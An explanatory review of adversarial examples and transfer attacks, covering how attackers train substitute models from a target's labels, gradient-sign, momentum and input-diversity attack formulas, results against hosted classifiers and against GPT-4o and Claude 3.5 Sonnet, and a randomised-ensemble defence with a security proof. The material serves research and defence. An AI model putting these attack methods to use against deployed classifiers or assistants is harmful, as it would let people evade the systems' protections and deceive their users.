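# Transfer attacks from substitute models and provable security for randomised classifier ensembles

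## Adversarial examples, hidden classifiers and security proofs

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled data to sort inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and non-spam. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers most often study images with changes too faint for a person to notice. A taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early cases to 2004, when researchers showed that linear spam filters have adversarial examples. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute such inputs for neural networks.

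Many companies keep their classifiers on a server, where users can submit an image and get a label back but cannot see the model. An attacker can still train or download a substitute model, compute a change to an image that fools the substitute, and send the changed image to the hidden model. This is called a transfer attack. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) proposed defending against it with a group of classifiers built on secret random choices, and gave a cryptography-style security proof for the design.

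### How a small change flips a label

The mechanism is easy to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input (for an image, the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1) by a weight, adds up the products, and returns +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, every weight is +0.1 or −0.1, and the total is +1.5. Suppose also that the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. Darkening every pixel that has a positive weight and brightening every pixel that has a negative one, each by 0.02, lowers the total by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 per pixel, or 2 over the whole image. The total is then −0.5, so the classifier returns −1 instead of +1.

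Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.06, because changes of ±0.02 with random signs mostly cancel. The number of pixels matters just as much. With ten pixels instead of 1,000, the best possible attack would shift the score by only 0.02.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) puts this in general form. If the weights have average size m, the input has n features, and no feature may change by more than c, the worst change moves the score by c·m·n. This grows with n even when c stays fixed. The error rate of their linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at c = 0.25. That is a quarter of the brightness range, but the images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.

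Write ρ for the change, or perturbation, and P for the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Usually P holds every ρ that alters no feature by more than c, and c is then the radius. A neural network has no single list of weights to read the signs from, so the attacker uses the gradient of the loss. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on input x with correct label y, and its gradient with respect to x gives, pixel by pixel, the direction that makes things worse. The one-step gradient-sign attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel the full distance:

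ρ = c · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For a linear classifier this is exactly the worst perturbation. For a deep network it is an approximation that treats the loss as linear, but it often works well enough. At c = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got a neural network to mislabel 89.4% of the attacked handwritten digits. They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Later work casts doubt on that explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and apply a linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction.

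Projected gradient descent repeats the step in smaller strides and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in essentially this form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than c back to the limit. The attacker often starts from a random point inside the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture does not cover attacks that search in other ways.

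### What the attacker knows

Computing either formula requires the parameters θ. NIST calls an attacker who has the parameters, the architecture and the training data a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the model and at most sends it inputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box.

Services differ in how much information they return for those inputs. Some return confidence scores, and an attacker can estimate a gradient from how the scores change. With hard-label access, the attacker gets only the final label, which stays the same until an input crosses a boundary between classes. The weakest attacker sends no queries and works from public data and public models.

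Attackers who know less about a model usually mount weaker attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, to withstand projected gradient descent. It labelled 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under transfer attacks.

Shi and colleagues use "black box" in a particular sense. Their attacker sees only the labels the classifier returns, but knows the training data, the training algorithm and the whole design of the defence. The attacker lacks only the outcome of the random choices made while building the defence, which acts as a cryptographic key. This attacker is closer to gray-box by NIST's definitions, and a guarantee that holds against it is stronger than one that also depends on keeping the design secret.

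An attacker's success also depends on whether its queries are nonadaptive, meaning all fixed before any answer comes back, or adaptive, meaning they can depend on earlier answers. Suppose an attacker wants to find where the label changes along a straight line between two images. Ten evenly spaced nonadaptive queries narrow the location to 1/11 of the line, while ten adaptive queries, each halving the remaining stretch, narrow it to 1/1,024. Attacks that follow the boundary between classes rely on this feedback. Shi and colleagues say these attacks need 10,000 or more adaptive queries; by 2025, NIST was reporting label-only and score-based methods that typically need fewer than 1,000. An intermediate kind of attacker sends queries in batches and reads the answers only after each batch, and the proof for the secret ensemble covers a single batch.

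### Three error rates

"Error" has three meanings in this literature. For a fixed classifier F, with probabilities taken over test inputs x and their correct labels y:

- Standard test error: Pr[ F(x) ≠ y ]
- Robust error: Pr[ F(x + ρ) ≠ y for at least one ρ in P ]
- Adversarial error against attacker A: Pr[ F(x + A(x, y)) ≠ y ], where A always returns a member of P

Say a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 untouched images, 900 of the images have a harmful perturbation within the radius, and a particular attacker gets 200 of the 1,000 mislabelled. The standard test error is 5%, the robust error is 90% and the adversarial error is 20%. Adversarial error cannot exceed robust error, because an attacker who succeeds has found a harmful perturbation. It is at least the standard test error if the attacker may leave an image unchanged and does so whenever the label is already wrong. Without that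 condition, an attacker can push a mislabelled image back to its right class. Shi and colleagues avoid this complication by starting each attack from an input that the classifier labels correctly.

The gap between 20% and 90% in the example is what matters for security. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call it obscurity, meaning that harmful inputs exist but a given attacker fails to find them. Any real attack gives only a lower bound on robust error, so a low measured error can mean a strong classifier or a weak attack. To tell which, they attacked published defences again with better search methods, including one that needs no gradient because it estimates slopes from pairs of nearby inputs. The accuracy of a defence that cleans images before classifying them fell from 75% to 0%, and that of another fell from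 75% to below 10%. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against attacks stayed close to 47%. One of the defended models lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack but fell to zero under a stronger attack, so testing with transfer attacks alone can make a defence look stronger than it is.

Adversarial examples may exist but remain undiscovered simply because nobody has searched hard enough. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a learning task where a defender can prove that the search is hard. The construction starts from any task with a vulnerable classifier and attaches to each input a short digital signature, a string that is easy to check but infeasible to produce without a secret key. The new classifier checks the signature first and rejects the input if the check fails, so an attacker who alters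 the image must forge a signature for the altered version. About as many adversarial examples exist as before, since trying every possible signature would work given unlimited computing time. But an attacker with realistic computing time cannot find them without breaking the signature scheme.

Natural photographs do not come with digital signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for ordinary image classification. Computational hardness can also hurt the defender. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a task for which a highly robust classifier exists but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn it.

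Shi and colleagues create the gap differently. Their attacker is limited more by information than by computing time, and must choose a perturbation without knowing which random choices went into the classifier. Harmful perturbations may well exist for every outcome of those choices, but the hope is that no single perturbation works for most outcomes.

### Ensembles and the option to abstain

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one answer, most simply by a vote. Some ensembles can also abstain, returning ω instead of a label when the votes disagree too much. An attack on such an ensemble succeeds only if F(x + ρ) is neither the original label nor ω. This makes the attack harder, because disrupting the vote may only cause an abstention, so the perturbation has to make enough models agree on another label.

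A classifier that always abstains, returning ω, has an adversarial error of zero but is useless. Shi and colleagues therefore count ω as a failure on clean images and as a success for the defender under attack. With that convention, the ordering in the last section no longer holds, because measured accuracy can be *higher* under attack than on clean inputs. An abstaining classifier's result under attack means little without the share of clean inputs it labels correctly.

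Someone also has to handle the inputs that get no label. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector, itself an ensemble, that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. A car approaching a traffic sign has no analyst to consult, a point Garg and colleagues make with a very similar example.

### Proof by reduction

Cryptographers usually prove security by reduction, which means showing that any method that breaks the system also yields a method that breaks something simpler. The system is therefore unbreakable if the simpler thing is.

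As a toy example, suppose an ensemble contains 50 binary classifiers, each trained with its own secret coin tosses, and returns a label only when all 50 agree. A perturbation must flip every member to change the ensemble's answer from +1 to −1. Anyone with a method for fooling such ensembles could also use it to fool a single classifier of this type. Because the data and the training algorithm are public, they could train 49 more classifiers, run the method on all 50, and use the resulting perturbation on the original. Fooling the ensemble is therefore at least as hard as fooling one member.

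Fooling all 50 members at once is much harder than fooling one. If a fixed perturbation flips each member's answer with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, it flips all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This calculation requires independence. An attacker who had learned the coin tosses from the ensemble's answers could choose a perturbation to suit all 50 members, and multiplying the probabilities would no longer be valid.

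The real construction tolerates some disagreement among its members and handles many classes, but the logic is the same. The simpler problem is to fool one randomised classifier without querying it. Shi and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that this is hard.

Security proofs normally rest on unproved assumptions. Shi (2020) notes in *Cryptographic approaches to security and optimization in machine learning* that nobody has proved that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist, although much of cryptography depends on them. People trust them because candidates have resisted attack. An assumption that is too strong makes the proof trivial and is hopeless to test by experiment, while one that is too weak may not support any reduction. Garg and colleagues explain why some assumption is hard to avoid when the attacker's only limit is computing time. A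 real gap between efficient and unlimited attackers would imply that certain problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check, are hard on average, so an unconditional proof of such a gap would also settle P versus NP.

A reduction gives researchers a narrower assumption to test. It doesn't protect against an attacker who breaks the proof's rules, for example by sending a second batch of queries when the proof allows only one. The problem assumed to be hard can also turn out to be easier than everyone thought. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an efficient way to find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but not whether anyone could find one. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*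 reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found one, which two years of expert review had missed. The estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations. The designers withdrew the scheme on July 29, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack still takes exponential time, and Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) notes that doubling the key size could in theory repair HAWK, but would sacrifice the efficiency that was its main advantage.

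An assumption can also turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the assumption that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, has no algorithm substantially faster than exponential time. Hundreds of studies relied on it, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that solves 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the machine-checked version of the proof confirms a slightly slower running time than the paper's, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. P versus NP remains open. Anthropic announced a refutation by its own model the same month. A theorem of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem is hard" remains correct when the hypothesis is false,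 but it no longer gives a reason to think the problem is hard.

Specialists had at least spent years trying to break those assumptions. An assumption about how neural networks behave after training on randomly relabelled data is specific to the data and the training algorithm, and Shi and colleagues tested theirs with two attack methods on CIFAR-10.

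## How an attacker trains a substitute model

A transfer attack works only if the substitute and the target misclassify the same perturbed inputs. For everyday photographs, a good substitute is easy to find because many trained networks are free to download. For a specialised task, there may be no public model and no labelled training data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) solved this problem by using the target to label the training data.

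### The attack step by step

Their attacker has hard-label access and knows neither the target's design nor its training data. The attack has six steps:

1. The attacker collects a small set S₀ of realistic seed inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit.
2. The attacker sends each image x to the target F and records the label F(x).
3. The attacker trains a substitute network G on these images and labels. Its architecture only has to suit the type of input.
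4. The attacker uses G to compute new images and adds them to the set.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, training G from scratch each time on the larger set.
6. The attacker computes a perturbation on the finished substitute, for example with the one-step gradient-sign attack, and submits the perturbed image to the target.

Step 4 matters most. Papernot and colleagues first tried picking the extra images with random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise does not resemble real inputs. They replaced it with a method they call Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian of G at an image x is a table with one row per class and one column per pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the score for that class changes as that pixel gets brighter. If J(x)[F(x)] is the row for the label that the target returned, the set for the next round is:

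Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ { x + λ · sign( J(x)[F(x)] ) : x ∈ Sₖ }

Here k is the round number and λ is the step size, which was 0.1 in the main experiments. A pixel with brightness 0.40 becomes 0.50 if its entry in the row is positive and 0.30 if the entry is negative. Each image yields one new image, moved in the direction in which the substitute's score changes fastest. The formula looks like the gradient-sign attack, but here the attacker uses the new images as training data rather than to fool a classifier. Their labels show how the target behaves where the substitute's output is changing quickly.

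### How many queries it takes

The set doubles in every round. If the attacker keeps the old answers, each round needs one query per new image, so n seeds and k rounds of augmentation take n · 2ᵏ queries in total. The table shows the count for 100 seeds. Its last column applies a cap that the researchers introduced later.

| Round | New queries | Total | Total with at most 400 new queries per round |
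|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seeds) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 2,000 |

Only the 100 seed queries are nonadaptive. All the others depend on earlier answers, because the attacker trained G on those answers and uses the label of x to choose a row of the Jacobian. Within a round, however, the attacker can compute all the new images before sending any, and so sends the queries in batches. An attack that stops after round 3 uses four batches, and 700 of its 800 queries are adaptive.

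The single-batch proof for Shi and colleagues' secret ensemble would not cover the last three. But the attacker they consider does not need these and can train substitutes on the public data.

The cap comes from a follow-up paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016). From round 4 on, the attacker augments only 400 images drawn at random from the set, using a technique called reservoir sampling. Over ten rounds, this cuts the total from 102,400 queries to 3,600. The attacker also flips the sign of λ every three rounds. Without the flip, repeated steps probably push many pixels past pure black or white, where the software clips them. After nine rounds, a substitute network trained without either change agreed with a target network on 78.01% of test images. Flipping the sign raised this to 89.28%, and adding the cap lowered it to 82.90%.

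### The first attacks on hosted models

The first target was a deep network at MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers for its users. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the service returned a network that was 94.97% accurate. They could not see its architecture or how the service had trained it. Starting from 150 other digits, they ran six rounds of augmentation and perturbed 10,000 test images with the one-step attack at a radius of 0.3. MetaMind's network mislabelled 84.24% of them. The paper reports 6,400 queries, but that is the count for 100 starting digits, and 150 would need 9,600.

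The seeds came from the same collection as the target's training data, which might have helped the attack. The researchers therefore drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad and started again. The new substitute labelled only 67.00% of test digits correctly, against 81.20% for the first, yet 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled MetaMind's network. A test on German traffic signs also indicated that a poor classifier can be a good substitute. Perturbations from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two substitutes with 71.42%.

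Papernot and colleagues also conclude that the substitute's architecture matters little, but it seems to matter somewhat in their own results. Across nine architectures, the success rate ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the highest rate came from an exact copy of the target's architecture.

Amazon and Google offered similar services, and each produced a digit classifier with an accuracy of about 92%. Here the substitute was a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability for each class. With 100 seeds, 800 queries and a radius of 0.3, Amazon's model mislabelled 96.19% of the perturbed images and Google's mislabelled 88.94%. With the sign flips, the cap and 2,000 queries, the figure for Google rose to 97.72%. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, which helps explain why a linear substitute did so well. Google had not disclosed its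 method.

These experiments showed that final labels are enough to build a working substitute, but they are weaker evidence of how well a strong image classifier would resist the attack. The researchers attacked models they had ordered for their own accounts, used one of the easiest datasets in the field, and changed each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range.

Perturbations also carried over between different kinds of model. In their follow-up, Papernot and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the same digits. A support vector machine, which places its boundaries as far as possible from the training examples, mislabelled 91.43% of the images perturbed to fool a logistic regression. A decision tree, which sorts images by a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels, mislabelled 87.42% of them. The neural network was the hardest to fool, mislabelling at most 38.27% of the images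 in any of the five perturbed sets. When all five models voted, the images made for the logistic regression fooled the vote 44.14% of the time. Variety among an ensemble's members is therefore weak protection if one perturbation can fool several of them at once.

An attack computed on a substitute can work better than one computed directly on the target. Papernot and colleagues tested this on a network that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly label adversarial examples computed during training. They trained it with perturbations of radius 0.15 and attacked it at 0.3. The one-step attack succeeded on 10.12% of images when they used the network's own gradients and on 38.54% when they used a substitute's. Training had made the target's gradients uninformative near the data without removing the adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking. When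 they trained with radius 0.3, the transfer attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time.

### What made transfer stronger

Later experiments moved from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. There, repeating the gradient step with a smaller step size nearly always fools the substitute, but the resulting perturbations often transfer worse than those from a single step. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) measured this with a network called Inception v3 as the substitute and its successor, Inception v4, as the target. The one-step attack fooled the substitute on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%. The repeated attack fooled the substitute on every image but the target on only 22.8%. The paper attributes the weaker transfer to overfitting, meaning that the repeated attack exploits quirks of the substitute that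 other models do not share.

Their remedy was momentum. The attacker keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The factor μ sets how much of the gradients from earlier steps the attacker keeps, and with μ = 0 the method is the ordinary repeated attack. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops a single large gradient from dominating the total. If a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign from step to step, its contributions mostly cancel, while a steady gradient builds up. With momentum, the attack still fooled Inception v3 every time, and its success on Inception v4 rose from 22.8% to 48.8%. Dong and colleagues used this method to win both attack contests at NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference.

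The next technique was input diversity, in which the attacker randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size before computing each gradient. The perturbation then has to work on many slightly different versions of the image, which makes it less dependent on details of the substitute.

Attackers can also compute one perturbation against several substitutes at once, reasoning that if it fools several models, it will probably fool another. They can average the models' losses, predicted probabilities or logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities). Dong and colleagues found that averaging the logits worked best.

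*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 images and a radius of 16/255 (about 0.06). The table shows some of the success rates as percentages. The substitute is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, except in the row with four substitutes. VGG-16 is also convolutional. ViT and Swin are transformers, which divide an image into patches and process the relations between them. DiffPure is a defence that cleans each image before a classifier sees it.

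| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 54.6 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Repeated steps | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 8.7 |
| Momentum | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 13.3 |
| Momentum and input diversity | 71.0 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 19.9 |
| Momentum, four convolutional substitutes | (a substitute) | 32.2 | 65.3 | 20.6 |
| OPS, the strongest single-substitute attack | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 88.9 |

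Each of the three ideas helped on every target shown, except that momentum alone did slightly worse than a single step against DiffPure. Perturbations transferred more easily to another convolutional network than to a transformer. OPS, the attack in the last row, combines many random image transformations with small random perturbations when it computes its gradients. It removes most of the difference between the two types of network, but attacks that evaluate many copies of an image need more computing time.

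### How the number and kind of substitutes matter

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, raised the number of substitutes from 1 to 64. They ran targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target returns a label that the attacker chose in advance, at a radius of 8/255. On ordinary image classifiers the success rate closely followed

success rate = a · log T + b

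where T is the number of substitutes. The slope a depended on the target's architecture, and b on things like the chosen label. Each doubling of T thus adds the same amount, so going from 32 substitutes to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two. The line also has to flatten before it reaches 100%. In untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts, Liu and colleagues had to shrink the radius to 2/255 to see the trend at all, because success would otherwise quickly have reached 100%.

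The gradients of different substitute networks often point in conflicting directions. When Liu and colleagues averaged the gradients of many substitutes, the result shrank towards zero and the attack stalled. They got the steady gains with methods that favour directions on which the gradients agree.

They also prove a theorem about how quickly the attack improves with more substitutes. It assumes that the substitutes are independent random draws from the same population as the target, and that the attacker's best perturbation against them approaches the best one against the whole population as the number of substitutes, T, grows. Under these assumptions, the gap in average loss between the two perturbations shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Downloaded networks do not strictly meet the first assumption, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker facing the secret ensemble of Shi and colleagues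 can meet it exactly by training as many binary classifiers as needed with fresh coin tosses. With enough classifiers, the attacker should come close to the best single perturbation against a random classifier of this type, so the ensemble's security depends on how often even that perturbation fails.

Choosing the right kind of substitute can matter more than using many of them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, tested 23 attacks against 11 defences at a radius of 16/255. Against an adversarially trained network, an ordinary repeated-step attack computed on a standard ResNet-50 had a reported success rate of 22.1%. The network mislabels 22.2% of the same images when they are unmodified, so the attack did not raise its error rate. With an adversarially trained substitute, the success rate rose to 62.0%. The same change raised the rate against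 DiffPure from 13.1% to 69.4%, but made little difference against DenseNet-121, an undefended network (79.6% with the standard substitute and 77.7% with the adversarially trained one). An attacker who knows the target's type of defence can therefore gain a lot by training the substitute the same way.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, on images that it had labelled correctly. The ordinary attack fooled it 55% of the time. The most successful attack, which used a separate network trained to produce perturbations in one pass, fooled it 94% of the time. The service uses its own set of labels, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for the ImageNet models.

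Perturbations also transfer to models that describe images in words. To attack these models, Liu and colleagues used 12 public CLIP models as substitutes. CLIP models convert images and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a matching caption. The attacker perturbs a photograph until its numbers resemble those of a picture of a different object, such as a cat. Liu and colleagues then asked a commercial model to describe the photograph and used another model to check whether the description mentioned that object.

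At a radius of 8/255, OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned the object in 22% of cases when it was a car and 58% when it was a cat. At 16/255, the figures were 52% and 99%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they were 18% and 56% at 8/255, and 42% and 91% at 16/255. The paper's headline figure of more than 90% against GPT-4o therefore holds only at the larger radius and only for some objects. Under a stricter test, which also counted an attack as a failure if the image looked badly distorted, success rates were above 30% for most objects at 8/255. Newer models have since replaced these targets, so the figures describe the situation in 2024.

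### Errors in measuring transfer

Zhao and colleagues judged only about half of the published comparisons of transfer attacks they examined to be fair. A common fault is comparing attacks that use different numbers of altered copies of an image for each gradient. Variance tuning, a later method that adds random noise to the copies, fooled a ResNet-50 68.62% of the time with 20 copies, while the older resizing-and-padding method fooled it 65.38% of the time with one copy. When Zhao and colleagues gave the older method 20 copies too, its success rate rose to 76.46%. It was the earliest of the five methods of this kind that they tested, and it beat all the later ones when each used the same number of copies.

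The number of steps can also distort results. Momentum attacks reach their peak within about ten steps and can then get worse, while many other attacks are still improving. If researchers stop every attack after ten steps, momentum attacks look better than they are. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps instead. They also found that almost all transfer attacks make more visible changes than the ordinary repeated attack at the same radius, so two attacks with equal radii aren't necessarily equally hard to notice.

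Wang and colleagues also report some practical faults in how attacks are tested. Several newer attacks did not beat older ones that were missing from the original comparisons. Some researchers test images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file cannot store, so the measured perturbation isn't the one a real service would receive. Others attack old versions of standard networks when more robust versions are available.

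The choice of target models can also make transfer look easier than it is. Earlier studies had mostly transferred perturbations from one convolutional network to another, so *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retested 12 attacks on 18 models from four families of network. It found that success rates had often been overestimated and that no single adversarial example fooled all the popular models.

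Uesato and colleagues warned of the opposite mistake, which is testing a defence only with weak attacks. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, ViT looks nearly immune to the repeated-step attack, which fooled it on 7.5% of images, but OPS fooled it on 90.6% of the same images with the same substitute and radius.

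## Why adversarial examples transfer between models

Two networks with different designs and training data can still mislabel the same perturbed image. Some explanations focus on where models place the boundaries between classes, and others on the patterns models learn from the data. The two kinds of explanation lead to different predictions about whether random choices in training can stop an attack.

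### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many independent directions of attack an image has. In their work, the radius c limits a perturbation's total length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes) rather than the change to each pixel. Let ‖g‖ be the length of the loss gradient at an image. The best perturbation then raises the loss by about c·‖g‖. If the model mislabels the image once the loss has risen by γ, the number of successful perturbations at right angles to one another is about

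(c · ‖g‖ / γ)²

up to the number of pixels. An attacker whose best perturbation raises the loss five times as much as necessary therefore has about 25 separate directions to choose from.

On MNIST, with perturbations of length 5 (the same as changing every pixel by about 0.18), Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 such directions that fooled a substitute network. Of these, 24.87 also fooled a deeper target. The directions span a continuous region, called an adversarial subspace, and a random perturbation of length 5 from this region fooled the substitute 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred, although random perturbations from the region still fooled the target 63% of the time.

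The overlap makes sense if the two models' boundaries are close together. In the adversarial direction, the substitute's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and an undefended target's boundary was only 0.32 from the substitute's. A perturbation of length 5 goes past both. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap only to 0.63. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close in random directions and in the direction of real images from other classes. The support vector machine was one exception, as its adversarial directions gave much larger gaps.

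### Where transfer is provable and where it fails

These measurements don't explain why the boundaries are close. Tramèr and colleagues looked for an explanation in the data and proved a result for two-class models of the form f(x) = w·φ(x) + b. The function φ turns an image into a list of features, and w weights them. In a neural network, φ is everything except the last layer.

The attack uses no model at all. It moves each image in the direction that leads from the average image of its own class to the average image of the other. Let d be half the difference between the two class averages after applying φ, and let Δ be the cosine of the angle between w and d. Moving the image changes its features by a·d + s·d′, where d′ is as long as d and at right angles to it. According to the theorem, the attack fools f with nonzero probability if Δ is well above the model's error rate and

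average of (−y·a) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · average of |s|

where y is the correct label, +1 or −1. In other words, a shift between the class averages of the images must remain mostly a shift between the class averages of the features, with little sideways movement.

The proof contains a slip that makes this condition too lenient. It assumes that the cosine between w and d′ is at most 1 − Δ, but the cosine can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). For Δ = 0.6, the bound is 0.8, not 0.4. The correct factor in front of |s| is therefore √(1 − Δ²)/Δ. Linear models are unaffected because their s is zero.

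Tramèr and colleagues tried the attack on handwritten 3s and 7s with a shift of length 4. The last column shows whether the model met the condition as published.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Neural network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

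One perturbation, computed from the data alone, thus partly fooled all four models. But adversarial examples need not transfer between accurate, fragile models. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering two central pixels in every digit so that the pair had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative alone. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the product distinguishes 3s from 7s perfectly.

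Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the linear and the quadratic model. Afterwards, small perturbations still fooled each model, but those that fooled one did not fool the other. An attacker could nevertheless fool both by adding together a perturbation for each model. An ensemble can therefore be open to a joint attack even if its members don't share adversarial examples.

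### Shared fragile features

In the altered digits, the two models relied on different patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image classifiers tend to rely on the same ones. They define a feature as any function h that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

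average of y · h(x) > 0

A useful feature h is non-robust if small perturbations can reverse its correlation with the label y, meaning that the lowest value of y · h(x + ρ) over all ρ in P, averaged over examples, is negative. Training rewards any useful feature, whether or not a person could see it. Since non-robust features come from the data, separately trained networks are likely to learn similar ones, and a perturbation that changes them will fool several networks.

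The main evidence is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels:

1. For each training image, choose a new class t.
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network return t.
3. Label the perturbed image t, although to a person it still shows the original class.
4. Train a new network on these images alone.
5. Test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

If adversarial perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network should learn nothing useful. The results were very different:

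| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, t chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, t fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence. With random labels, a little of the accuracy can come from robust features that the perturbation adds, as Gabriel Goh found in a follow-up that Ilyas and colleagues cite. When all dogs are relabelled as cats, for example, the visible features indicate the wrong class and lower the network's accuracy on the real test set.

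To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the last kind of dataset, with perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this dataset. This fits the shared-feature account, but five is a small sample, and the architectures most like a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

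Later work extends and limits this account. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the relabelling method to five medical image datasets and found useful fragile features in them too. But not every adversarial example uses such features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't transfer, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs. If the account is right, bugs should transfer poorly, as Nakkiran's did.

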